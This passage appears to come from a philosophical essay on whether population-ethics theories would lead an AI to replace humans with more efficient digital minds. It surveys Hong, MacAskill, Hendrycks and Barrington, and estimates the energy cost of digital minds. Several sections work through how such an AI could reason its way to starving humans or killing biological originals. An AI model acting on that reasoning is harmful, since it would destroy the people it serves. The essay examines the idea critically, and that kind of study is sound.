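Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount $c$ from each life's welfare before adding, so a life must be better than barely worth living to count as a gain. The human then contributes $1 - c$ and the ten digital minds contribute $10(100 - c)$, so the swap is an improvement whenever $c$ is below 111. A value of $c$ above 111 would rule out the swap, but every life in the example would then count as a loss, and the best population would be an empty one.

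| Theory | 100 humans | After the first swap | After all 100 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | about 10 | 100 |
| Prioritarian, with a square root | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Critical-level, with $c = 0.5$ | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |

### Person-affecting views and their price

Person-affecting views seem made for this problem, but whether they help depends on how strictly one holds them.

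On a strong person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if somebody is better or worse off in it. Existing doesn't make the ten digital minds better off, because beings who never exist have no level of welfare to compare with. Nobody gains from the swap, so Beneficent Replacement is false. Of the established theories that Hong examines, only strong person-affecting views rule it out.

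They face problems as a result. One is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which is that the victims of a bad policy might never have existed without it. The same problem underlies Shiller's principles about future generations. In Hong's version, exploiting the environment gives people now alive a welfare of 110 and people born later 50. Conserving it gives people now alive 100 and a different set of people born later 100. Conserving seems clearly right, but a strong person-affecting view can't count exploiting as worse, because exploiting makes nobody worse off.

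The other part is incomparability, which means that neither population is better and they aren't equally good either. If the swap makes things neither better nor worse, the populations must be incomparable, because treating them as equally good leads to a contradiction. Suppose the population after the first swap, which includes a digital mind that Hong names Super Siri, is exactly as good as the original 100 humans. Making Super Siri 100 times happier and changing nothing else would be an improvement, because Super Siri gains and nobody loses. The improved population would then also be better than the original 100 humans. But Super Siri doesn't exist in the original population, and nobody else is better off than they were there. A strong view doesn't allow an outcome to be better when it is better for no one, so the two populations can't be equally good.

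Large decisions nearly always change who is born later, so a theory with this much incomparability can rank very few pairs of futures. It would give an AI no reason either to replace future humans or to keep bringing them into existence. The AI would have to decide on other grounds, and a consideration as minor as the price of electricity might settle the choice.

The philosopher Ralf Bader defends a version that leaves fewer populations incomparable, because those of the same size can be compared. As Hong describes it, this view blocks the swap of one human for ten digital minds because the populations differ in size. It would presumably approve of swapping one human for *one* happier digital mind, and an AI could replace all humans by repeating that swap.

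Weak person-affecting views avoid most of these problems. On these views, an outcome can be better because it is better for someone, but also for other reasons, possibly including higher total or average welfare. A weak view can therefore favor conserving the environment, but for the same reason it can favor replacement, since 999 extra units of welfare may outweigh the fact that nobody in particular gained them.

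Existing people have firmer protection than their descendants. If an AI kills a woman of 40 to make room for new minds, she loses the rest of her life and nobody is better off, so even a strong view can count the result as worse. As with Nozick's monster, this protection weakens once the digital minds exist. Suppose ten of them are already running on very little power, and the resources that keep one person alive would raise their combined welfare by 1,000 units. Without those resources, the person would die and lose 1 unit. An AI that adds up gains and losses among existing beings would give the resources to the digital minds.

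An AI could thus go from protecting humans to starving them in two steps. First it creates digital minds while there is spare capacity, which harms nobody. Later it gives those minds the humans' resources, which benefits the minds far more than it harms the humans. The humans end up worse off than they were at the start, and no one who existed then is better off, so an AI that looked ahead might refuse to create the minds. But if companies have already created them, the AI never faces that choice.

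### Group prioritarianism

Hong wants a theory on which a world without humans is worse, rather than unranked. He keeps the prioritarian's concave function but applies it to groups instead of individuals.

In one of Hong's motivating cases, a piece of land could become a nature preserve or a shopping mall. The preserve would allow 100 polar bears to live with 5 units of welfare each per year. The mall would give 1,000 humans 1 unit each and leave no bears. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would choose the preserve. The usual explanation is that biodiversity is valuable apart from anyone's welfare. Hong instead argues that the bears as a group have little welfare, and that welfare does more good when it goes to a worse-off group.

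For humans and digital minds, the value of an outcome is

$$O = g(W_h) + g(W_d),$$

where $W_h$ is the total welfare of all humans, $W_d$ is the total welfare of all digital minds, and $g$ is concave. In Hong's example digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, since ten minds with 100 times the welfare replace one human. Let $x$ be the share of resources that goes to humans. If $g$ is a square root, the best share maximizes $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1000(1-x)}$. At the maximum, moving a little more to humans gains exactly as much as it costs:

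$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = \frac{\sqrt{1000}}{2\sqrt{1-x}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{1-x}{x} = 1000.$$

Humans get one part in 1,001, or about 0.1%. With a ten-thousandfold gap, they would get the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom mention.

If $g$ is a logarithm, the sum to maximize is $\ln x + \ln(1-x) + \ln 1000$. The last term is constant, so the efficiency of digital minds doesn't affect the split, and humans get half. If $g$ is a fourth root, they get one eleventh. We can't tell from the intuition about polar bears which curve is right, though the choice can change humans' share several hundredfold.

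With enough resources for eight billion humans, keeping 0.1% would leave about eight million. In the chain of 100 humans, however, 0.1% is a tenth of a person, and under the square root the final swap raises value from about 315.6 with one human left to about 316.2 with none. Beneficent Replacement still fails as a general principle, because some swap makes things worse in a large enough population, but people in a small settlement can't count on that to protect them.

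Hong needs one more principle to prevent a society from gaining value merely by dividing into more groups. Suppose a society with a total welfare of 1,000 begins to oppress bald people very slightly, so that they become a separate group, and each group has a welfare of 500. If the society's value is the sum of the square roots of its groups' welfare, it rises from about 32 to nearly 45. Hong calls this ridiculous. He therefore holds that populations with different groups are incomparable, just as populations with different people are incomparable on a strong person-affecting view.

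This principle gives an AI no reason to create digital minds. It also protects humans once digital minds exist, which the person-affecting views failed to do. Humans already exist, so the human group is part of every future open to us. A future in which both groups live on is therefore comparable with one in which digital minds arrive and humans die out, and the second is worse if $g$ is concave enough. But the principle also implies that creating a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse. Hong considers a weaker principle that would avoid this implication, but it would let a large enough gain in total welfare outweigh the loss of humanity.

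### How to draw the groups

The theory's conclusions depend on which groups count. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and something like total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to a single group. Both of those views favor replacement, so the theory protects humans only if humans and digital minds count as separate groups.

Hong suggests as a rule of thumb that groups matter when membership helps to explain large differences in welfare. Humans and digital minds easily qualify as such groups. But "everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob" may qualify too, and if groups like that count, we are back to prioritarianism.

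Hong replies that this refutes only one rule for drawing groups. He draws a comparison with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis analyzed them by asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. We need our judgments about counterfactuals to work out which worlds are most similar, yet the theory is still informative. Similarly, Hong says, we use our judgments about fair distribution to find out which groups matter. Nobody thinks a benefit does more good because it goes to Bob's group, so it isn't one of the groups that matter.

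This is a fair defense of the theory for people who already think humanity deserves a share. It would do little to persuade an AI without that intuition, because the AI would find no reason to draw the line where we do.

Humans' share also depends on the number of groups. With a logarithm, each group gets an equal share, so humans get half only if all digital minds count as one group. If there were 99 distinct kinds of digital mind, humans would get 1%. Hong discusses a related worry, in which each human is replaced by ten minds that form their own new group. He thinks we couldn't really do this, because we would have to treat every set of minds differently as a society. It might be easy for a powerful AI, which could design minds with separate languages, bodies and histories.

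Another objection is that these views make present choices depend on how happy people were in the past. Parfit complained that on the average view we would have to study the ancient Egyptians before deciding whether to have children, because very happy Egyptians would raise the average that our children have to beat. Group prioritarianism has a milder form of this problem, since whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian today or to somebody else may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Hong accepts this and thinks that a group's history should matter, for instance when people decide on reparations for past oppression.

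But counting past welfare would weaken humanity's claim, because billions of humans have already lived and no digital minds have. Let $P$ be the welfare that humans have already enjoyed, and let $R$ be the welfare they could get from all remaining resources. With a logarithm, the best plan gives humans enough resources for $(R - P)/2$ more welfare, or nothing if $P$ exceeds $R$. An AI with galaxies of resources could ignore $P$, because $R$ would be far larger. If the AI were confined to Earth, $P$ might be large enough to reduce humanity's share to zero.

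Hong's hardest case has a tiny group of extremely happy royalty, the Few, and an enormous group whose lives are barely worth living, the Masses. The Masses are so numerous that their total welfare is greater, which makes them better off as a group. A rare resource could either double the welfare of every one of the Masses or create one more member of the Few, whose life would be only okay. If $g$ is concave enough, the theory ranks creating the okay life higher.

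Hong offers two responses. The first is to measure a group's welfare differently, so that numbers count for less as the group grows. The second is to accept the result, because humans are the Few compared with insects, and a theory that always favored the Masses might give our resources to insects. A theory that always favored the happiest group would give those resources to digital minds. Hong calls his view a reasonable middle ground and says that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival." The case for the theory therefore rests heavily on the conclusion it was supposed to support.

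### Variety instead of groups

A theory could also protect humans by valuing variety directly. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill starts from two principles common to almost all prominent population theories. Under the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Under anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of beings at each level of welfare.

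Together, Pareto and Anonymity favor a world of identical copies. Suppose a world contains a vast number of excellent lives, no two alike. If every life were raised to the level of the best one without becoming more similar to the others, the world would be better, by Pareto. By Anonymity, this improved world is exactly as good as one with the same number of identical copies of the best life. The world of copies is therefore better than the original, varied world. MacAskill concludes that, on almost all existing theories, the best possible future consists of endless copies of whichever minds produce the most value per unit of resources.

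On his alternative, the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar experiences exist. He compares the possible kinds of experience to a color wheel. Each experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and each additional similar experience adds less light. A toy version divides the wheel into nine cells, one for each kind of experience, and an amount of welfare $x$ in a cell yields a brightness of $x/(x+1)$, which never reaches 1. Copies of a single experience light at most six cells, so a world of copies is always worth less than 6, however large it grows, while a varied world can approach 9.

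Humans would benefit from this if they had kinds of experience that no other minds had. But the theory values kinds of experience regardless of who has them. If falling in love feels the same to digital minds, they can provide that experience for less money. By default, MacAskill also has value grow nearly in proportion to the number of near-copies until that number becomes very large. For an AI deciding what to do with one planet, his theory might therefore give much the same answer as total utilitarianism. Groups are hard to define in Hong's theory, but once humans count as one, digital minds that imitate them cannot take their share.

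MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that, if suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, more suffering hardly counts in a world that already contains enough suffering of a similar kind.

### Eigenism

The theories above evaluate outcomes from no particular agent's point of view. In 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an alternative called Eigenism, under which each agent should weight a being's welfare by how much of the agent's own identity that being carries. Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argues against the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*.

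The formula is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_i c_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a being's welfare and $c_i$ is its connectedness to the agent. Your spouse is highly connected to you because the two of you share years of memories, and a stranger abroad is hardly connected at all. When several beings carry the same information, they divide the credit for it.

If every being has the same fixed weight, $S$ is total welfare multiplied by a constant, and Eigenism ranks outcomes as total utilitarianism does. Adelstein notes, however, that the total amount of concern in the theory is constant. If $n$ beings share it equally, each weight is $1/n$ and $S$ is average welfare. Both versions favor replacement, so any protection for humans has to come from unequal weights.

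Hong's example gives a threshold for how unequal they must be. The human contributes $c_h \times 1$, and the ten digital minds contribute $10 \times c_d \times 100$. If the other weights stay the same, the swap makes things worse only when

$$c_h > 1000\,c_d.$$

Each human must weigh more than 1,000 times as much as each digital mind.

Hendrycks's illustrative estimates make you hundreds of billions of times as important to yourself as a foreign stranger is. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the estimates also give the family dog about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Weights like these easily protect a human agent's family from being replaced by unfamiliar digital minds, but foreign strangers have so little weight that they might not be protected.

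When the agent is an AI, connectedness to that AI is what counts, and the AI may well be most closely connected to its own copies. As a remedy, Hendrycks proposes building AIs that share a long private history with particular people, so that each person carries part of some AI's identity. An attack on humanity would then threaten many AIs, giving them reason to resist it. The proposal assumes that many AIs will have comparable power.

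The rule about shared information could also lead an eigenist AI to favor digital minds more strongly than a utilitarian would. Suppose an AI runs as ten copies, and all ten remember a conversation with one human. Eleven beings carry that memory, so each gets one-eleventh of the credit. For that conversation, the human weighs only as much as each copy, whereas Hong's example requires the human to weigh a thousand times as much.

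### Adelstein's objections

Adelstein thinks similarity has no moral importance in itself. Eigenism gives you more reason to care about one of two otherwise identical people if that person shares your favorite color. It also implies that if two alien species have equally rich lives, you should care more about the one whose brains happen to resemble ours. Adelstein also thinks Hendrycks misdescribes love. In his view, you should save your child for the child's sake, whereas Eigenism treats the child as partly you and implies that you should save a stranger's child instead if that child happened to resemble you more.

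His objection about copies is more serious for replacement. The theory implies that if an enormous number of copies of John are already suffering, creating 100 quadrillion more is hardly bad, because the copies divide the same concern among themselves. It also implies that if a copy of Earth existed elsewhere in the universe, it might not be bad for everyone here to die. An AI that held this theory could reach a similar conclusion without a second Earth. If it had scanned everybody's brain and run the scans as digital minds, the theory would make the biological originals largely redundant, and the AI could kill them with little loss of value.

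Adelstein also argues that the theory shares the defects of average utilitarianism. If everyone is extremely miserable, creating a crowd of slightly less miserable people counts as a great improvement, because they draw concern away from those who are worse off. Improving everyone's life and adding some moderately happy people can count as a loss.

Hendrycks does not appear to have replied publicly. He describes his numerical estimates as illustrative, which answers complaints about the dog but not the objections about copies and averages. Those objections follow from dividing a fixed amount of concern and would arise with any numbers.

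### From ranking outcomes to choosing acts

Hong and Hendrycks both try to protect humans by changing how an agent values outcomes. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, considers an AI trained to believe that some group of humans is more valuable than any number of super-beneficiaries. If that belief is false, a capable learner might find evidence against it and drop it. If developers made the belief too firm to drop, it would distort the AI's other beliefs. For example, the AI might conclude that humans are so valuable because of their DNA, and replace us with mindless creatures that have human DNA.

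Barrington would rather give the AI an absolute constraint against certain acts. In his model, the AI first compares acts by how badly it expects them to violate its duties, and rounds the result so that very small risks count as zero. It uses value only to break ties. Driving to the supermarket carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, but the expected violation rounds to zero, so the AI may drive. Killing a population doesn't round to zero, and no amount of happiness can make up for it, so the AI wouldn't kill humans to create a world of digital minds even if it believed that world would be far better. Developers would have to word the constraint carefully, because an AI forbidden to kill people might still make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

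An AI of this kind could accept every step of Hong's chain and still leave humans alone, so a proof that an axiology favors replacement doesn't establish what an AI that holds that axiology will do. It also doesn't establish which axiology an AI will hold. An AI faced with Hong's results could reject the standard theories, as he did, or keep them and accept the replacement of humanity.

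## Estimates of how much welfare digital minds could get from the same resources

All of these rankings are based on the assumption that digital minds would get more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Hong stipulated a thousandfold advantage, but engineers know how much computation a watt can power, which gives some idea of how realistic that figure is.

### Nine paths to a more efficient mind

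Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could produce more welfare than humans from the same resources. One large advantage would be enough to give an impartial AI a reason to replace humans.

Digital minds could reproduce very quickly. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program almost at once, so their population could grow until it ran out of chips or power. This growth would add welfare on any theory under which such minds have welfare, provided new beings count as a gain. Copying doesn't make any single mind more efficient, but it means that available resources would soon be used. It also makes minds disposable. If a newer version does more with the same hardware, its owner has a reason to delete the old one, so a huge population might consist mostly of minds that die young.

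The resources needed to support a mind also matter on nearly any theory of welfare. A digital mind needs no farmland or dental care, and a virtual house takes almost no resources to build.

Speed is more controversial. Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think a humanlike mind could run thousands or perhaps millions of times as fast as a brain. It could experience thousands of years in one calendar year. This would increase its welfare only if welfare depends on experienced time rather than clock time.

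Two of the paths require a theory of welfare on which pleasure counts, either hedonism or an objective list that includes it. One is "hedonic skew", which means spending more of one's life feeling good. Humans evolved to feel pleasure where it helped them reproduce, and only in limited amounts. Food stops being delicious once we are full, and we get bored with almost anything that stays the same. A designer of digital minds could leave out boredom and most of the pain. Changing humans to match would probably be harder, as Shiller argued, and a drastic enough change might destroy the original person.

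The other path is "hedonic range", which means feeling pleasures more intense than any human has felt. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no meal or mating matters nearly as much per second. Natural selection would therefore tend to favor agony that is stronger than ecstasy, but a designer could make them equally strong. This is a good argument that pleasure can exceed the human maximum, but it provides no method for building a mind that feels such pleasure, and Shulman and Bostrom call this path more speculative.

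Two more paths require a desire theory of welfare. An engineer could make a mind whose preferences are easy to satisfy, such as one that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. That preference would be satisfied for billions of years without anyone spending resources on it. The mind might not even have to be conscious, if a preference is just whatever best explains a system's goal-directed behavior. Some desire theorists would not count this preference, because they already exclude unreasonable ones like an obsession with counting blades of grass. Designers could meet that objection by building minds that want love and knowledge, and putting them in virtual worlds where both are easy to find.

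Preference strength is harder to make sense of. If a function $u$ describes everything a mind would choose, including its choices between gambles, then $1000u$ describes the same choices, so we can't tell from them whether the mind wants things a thousand times as much as we do. We could give every mind's preferences equal weight, which would mostly rule out any advantage digital minds get from stronger preferences, but then a digital thermostat might count for as much as a person.

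On objective-list theories, a digital mind could be better off by knowing more than any human, having closer and longer friendships, or pursuing immensely complicated projects without losing interest. It could also behave faultlessly from its first day. Some philosophers think welfare consists in flourishing as the kind of being one is. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish at least as much as humans in this sense, though they find it less clear what it would mean to flourish a thousand times as much.

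The ninth path is mind scale, which means building minds much smaller or larger than ours. This could produce more welfare from the same resources under any theory of welfare, depending on how welfare grows with a mind's size.

An AI or a company could use several of these paths to produce misery just as efficiently. The research overview *Digital Minds* cites Saad and Bradley's warning that digital suffering could quickly grow to far exceed other suffering.

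### How much power a digital mind would need

Of the ways digital minds could get more welfare from the same resources, needing fewer resources to run is the easiest to check with numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, such as modeling what neurons do and scaling up from programs that imitate parts of the brain. Carlsmith found estimates from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second) plausible. He thought $10^{15}$ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ would be required.

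The other number we need is how much computation a chip gets from a watt. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), NVIDIA's H100 chip delivers up to $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s per watt. A mind that needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would therefore draw

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.4 \times 10^{12}} \approx 714 \text{ watts}.$$

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so on this measure it is about 36 times as efficient as the chip. But people also use energy for heating, transport, industry and other purposes. Humanity consumes roughly 600 exajoules a year in total, or about 2,400 watts for each of eight billion people. With one person's share, an AI could run 3.4 digital minds on H100s.

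| Computation per mind | Power on an H100 | Minds per human, H100 | After 10 years of the trend | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ FLOP/s | 7 watts | 340 | 9,700 | 280,000 |
| $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 714 watts | 3.4 | 97 | 2,800 |
| $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | 71 kilowatts | 0.03 | 1 | 28 |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP/s | 714 megawatts | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

These ratios rest on several assumptions:

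- A human costs 2,400 watts, the world average. If an AI counted only the 100 watts or so in a person's food, every ratio would be 24 times lower, and on H100s humans would beat digital minds in the $10^{15}$ row.
- A program that can do what a brain does also has a person's experiences, and its life is exactly as good as a human's.
- It runs all day at human speed on a chip working at its rated maximum. Cooling, memory and manufacturing cost nothing. Carlsmith warns that memory and the movement of data are often the real bottleneck.
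- Efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year from the H100's level. After 20 years, chips would be about 23 times as efficient as the brain is on the $10^{15}$ estimate, and physics may not allow that.

Using $10^{17}$ instead of $10^{13}$ changes the ratio ten thousandfold, more than 20 years of progress in chips would. Better neuroscience would therefore help more than better chip forecasts in estimating how badly humans would lose this comparison.

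Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. Computers would reach this ratio if they matched the brain's energy efficiency, since the 2,400 watts that support one human could then run 120 minds at 20 watts each. If the trend continues, this would happen in about 2035. Reaching Hong's thousandfold advantage through energy savings alone would take until about 2041.

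Chips on sale in 2026 are already more efficient than the H100. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* advertises up to 50 times as much output per megawatt from Blackwell chips as from the H100's generation when running one particular language model, and up to another tenfold gain from Blackwell's successors. Part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic. We don't know how imprecise a digital mind's arithmetic could be before it affected what the mind felt.

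Hardware would also cost more than electricity. One H100 delivers about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and, according to Epoch AI, cost $34,000 in 2022. If it lasts five years, the mind's hardware costs $6,800 a year, which is more than many humans live on, while power costs roughly $600 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. But Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Ten years at that rate would cut the $6,800 to about $130.

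Today's AI chips couldn't run many such minds. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If each chip matched an H100, together they could run about 20 million minds that each needed $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, or one for every 400 people.

### Whether faster minds gain more

A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour later said that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that if those seconds had been painful, we would have no good reason to think the pain was worse because it seemed to last so long.

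Mogensen considers two theories of what makes time seem slow. On one, events seem slow when our thoughts run unusually fast beside them. But it is hard to see why having more thoughts during a pain should in itself make the pain worse. On the other, experience comes in frames, like a film, and time seems slower when there are more frames per second. That could make a pain worse if each frame is a short burst of pain followed by an unconscious gap, because more frames would leave less time for gaps. But if a burst lasts $x$ milliseconds and a gap lasts $y$, then closing every gap multiplies the pain by only

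$$1 + \frac{y}{x}.$$

If the gaps between bursts of consciousness are as long as the bursts, running a mind faster can at most double its pain. A millionfold increase would require us to be unconscious for all but a millionth of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time.

The strongest argument that a simulation's speed doesn't affect how much welfare it contains is a thought experiment. Probes record everything that happens in Simone's brain from birth to death, and a computer replays the recording as a conscious simulation. One run takes an hour and another takes decades. Both feel identical from the inside, so many people conclude that they must contain the same amount of welfare.

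Mogensen replies that experiences can feel identical without being equally good or bad. In a plain summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen pairs each instant of a steady one-second pain with an instant of a steady two-second pain. The two instants in each pair feel the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse. A commenter objects that every number between 0 and 1 can also be paired with a number between 0 and 2, though the ranges are obviously different, so pairing instants may be a poor test of whether two experiences feel the same. Another commenter points out that slowing a processor only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and thinks the pauses matter no more than time spent unconscious. This second reply seems to me more damaging, because it explains how a slower run could take longer without containing any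 more pleasure or pain.

Mogensen concludes that we should give much less weight to fast digital minds. The replacement argument doesn't depend much on this dispute, because running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human therefore needs about as much hardware as a thousand minds at human speed, and an AI that agreed with Mogensen could build the thousand instead. The ratios in the table already assume human speed. Speed matters more to an AI with a person-affecting view, because running faster lets existing beings use far more resources.

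If only clock time counts, slow minds might be the most efficient. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed needs about a thousandth of the computation per second. If an hour of its pleasure is worth as much as an hour of ours, the same power supports a thousand times as much welfare, even though each mind takes about an hour to have a thought that takes us a few seconds. This is hard to believe, which gives us some reason to doubt that clock time is the right measure.

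### Tiny minds and giant ones

So far the digital minds have been about as large as human ones, but nothing in the argument requires that. Suppose a mind of size $s$ costs $s$ units of resources and has welfare $s^a$, with a human-sized mind at $s = 1$. A budget of $R$ buys $R/s$ minds, so total welfare is

$$\frac{R}{s} \times s^a = R\,s^{a-1}.$$

Suppose a mind's welfare is proportional to the resources it uses, raised to the power $a$. If $a$ is less than 1, the same resources produce more total welfare when divided among smaller minds. With $a = 0.5$, a mind that uses a millionth of the resources of a human-sized mind has a thousandth of its welfare, so a million of these small minds together have a thousand times as much welfare as one human-sized mind. If $a$ is greater than 1, the AI should use all the resources for a single giant mind. Human-sized minds would produce the most welfare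 only if the relationship changed near our size, for example if no smaller mind could be sentient. Shulman and Bostrom think that would be a suspicious coincidence.

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, a title that plays on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", Sebo (2023) works out what utilitarianism implies for tiny minds. If a million people each have a million units of pleasure, doubling the population while each person loses one unit nearly doubles the total. Repeating this eventually produces an unimaginable number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and on the total view this outcome is better than the original one. Sebo replaces these people with ants. If the ants would have more pleasure in total than humans, utilitarianism favors creating the ants.

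Sebo cites an estimate that Earth has between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ neurons, most of them in insects and other small arthropods, fish, and microscopic worms that have about 300 neurons each. Human brains, with roughly 86 billion neurons each, account for less than 1%. Sebo doubts that welfare is simply proportional to neuron count, but if it were, humans would already have a negligible share of it, even without digital minds.

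Sebo would rather accept the conclusion in theory than give up utilitarianism, but thinks we can often avoid it in practice, because we don't know how to give insects good lives and because a good future for anyone may depend on humanity surviving. Neither reason would apply for long to a powerful AI, which could design small minds that enjoyed themselves and look after the future without us. Sebo also expects that utilitarians who settled space could support far more happy beings on solar-powered computers than on terraformed planets.

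Humanlike digital minds, including copies of people, could themselves be replaced by more efficient designs, like the replacements in Suboptimal Earth. A digital copy of a person would include everything the brain uses for sharp eyesight, but Shulman and Bostrom note that blind people seem just as aware as everyone else. An AI seeking efficiency would have reason to remove that part, and a hedonist AI might keep removing parts until it reached Bostrom's hedonium.

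### Whether such different minds can be compared

To say that an ant has a millionth of a human's welfare, or that a machine has a thousand times as much, we need a unit of welfare that applies to both minds, and it isn't clear that one exists. Even the amounts of conscious thinking that two very different minds do may not be comparable. Mogensen suggests that comparing them is like asking whether more charge has passed through a wire than water through a pipe.

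Some experts share this worry. In their survey of experts, Caviola and Saad asked about super-beneficiaries, which they defined as digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Some participants questioned whether this definition means anything. Others thought that extra computing power might help a mind distinguish between similar states without making it much happier. If there is no common unit of welfare, an AI can't do the calculation that step 4 requires.

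The comparison is much easier when the digital mind is a faithful copy of a human one. If both have the same experiences and one needs less power, we don't need a theory of how human joy compares with machine joy. This is the most secure version of step 4, because it relies only on how much power it takes to sustain each mind. The digital mind's advantage is fairly modest, about 3 to 1 on H100s and 120 to 1 once computers match the brain's efficiency, but an AI that simply adds up welfare would act on an advantage of even 1%.

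### Betting on sentience

Even the secure version fails if the copies feel nothing. Sebo points out that nobody can directly check whether another mind is conscious, and that theories of consciousness differ enormously on which things are conscious, with panpsychist theories including even microbes.

An AI that maximizes expected welfare could favor digital minds without knowing whether they are sentient. Suppose they would get $g$ times as much welfare as humans from the same resources if they are sentient, and none if they aren't. If the probability that they are sentient is $p$, their expected welfare is $pg$ times that of humans. With a thousandfold gain and a 1% chance of sentience, this is $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ times, so the AI should choose the digital minds. With the same gain, it should do so whenever $p$ is above one in a thousand.

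Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because of a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks for $10 and promises to return tomorrow with more. You don't believe it, so the mugger keeps raising the promised amount faster than your confidence falls. Eventually, handing over the money has the higher expected value. Sebo's version, "Pascal's bugging", involves microbes. If there are enough of them, their expected interests could outweigh those of every animal we can see, even if the chance that they feel anything is astronomically small. One response, which Sebo takes seriously, is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, though someone has to choose the threshold.

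That response doesn't help humans if the digital minds have a 1% chance of being sentient, because 1% isn't a tiny probability. Hardly anybody would board a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing. A better objection is that copies of one design are probably all sentient or all not, so building a trillion of them doesn't spread the risk. An AI that replaced humanity with them would have a 1% chance of getting 1,000 times as much welfare and a 99% chance of getting none. If it disliked risk enough to value outcomes by the square root of their total welfare, keeping humans would be worth 1 and replacing them would be worth only $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$. It would keep humans unless the chance of sentience was above about 3%.

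If the AI replaced humans with machines that turned out not to be sentient, the machines might go on writing songs, telling jokes and reporting that they were happy without feeling anything. By the AI's own standard, this would be about the worst thing it could do short of causing suffering. It might never discover the mistake. The participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected some systems without experience to claim falsely that they had it, and some digital minds to deny theirs, so asking the machines wouldn't tell it much. The AI would also have destroyed the humans, whose brains and reports of what they feel are the best evidence anyone has about sentience.

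More efficient minds may also be less likely to be sentient. Participants thought simulations of brains were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience, but those simulations also include all the human machinery that takes so much power to run. Any part that an AI removes to save power might be necessary for experience. An AI would therefore be wrong to multiply a 90% chance that a faithful copy is sentient by the thousandfold gain from a stripped-down mind. A correct calculation might favor something much closer to a human brain. The AI would also have good reason to study the question for a long time before doing anything irreversible.

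### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey covered only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median participant gave a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one, with 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad also mention a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), which asked about AI with subjective experience. The median date for a 50% chance of such AI was also 2050, among both AI researchers and the American public.

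They then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, and to estimate how fast the total capacity for welfare would grow.

| Capacity of all digital minds matches | Median time after the first | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
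| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. One participant reasoned that a trillion minds at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each would need $10^{27}$ FLOP/s, which might be available because chips and software are improving so fast. On H100s, that would take about 37 times as much power as humanity now uses, while a billion minds would need less than 4% of current use. So the median forecast for a billion minds looks feasible with existing technology, while the one for a trillion requires large gains in efficiency, a lot of new power, or both.

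Participants were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. The median participant estimated that they would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Most of the expected growth therefore comes from large numbers of more ordinary minds.

Digital minds capable of welfare could also suffer, and a fifth of those who answered expected digital minds to be worse off than if they felt nothing. But they were imagining minds that companies build for work. An AI that cared about welfare would presumably design happier ones.

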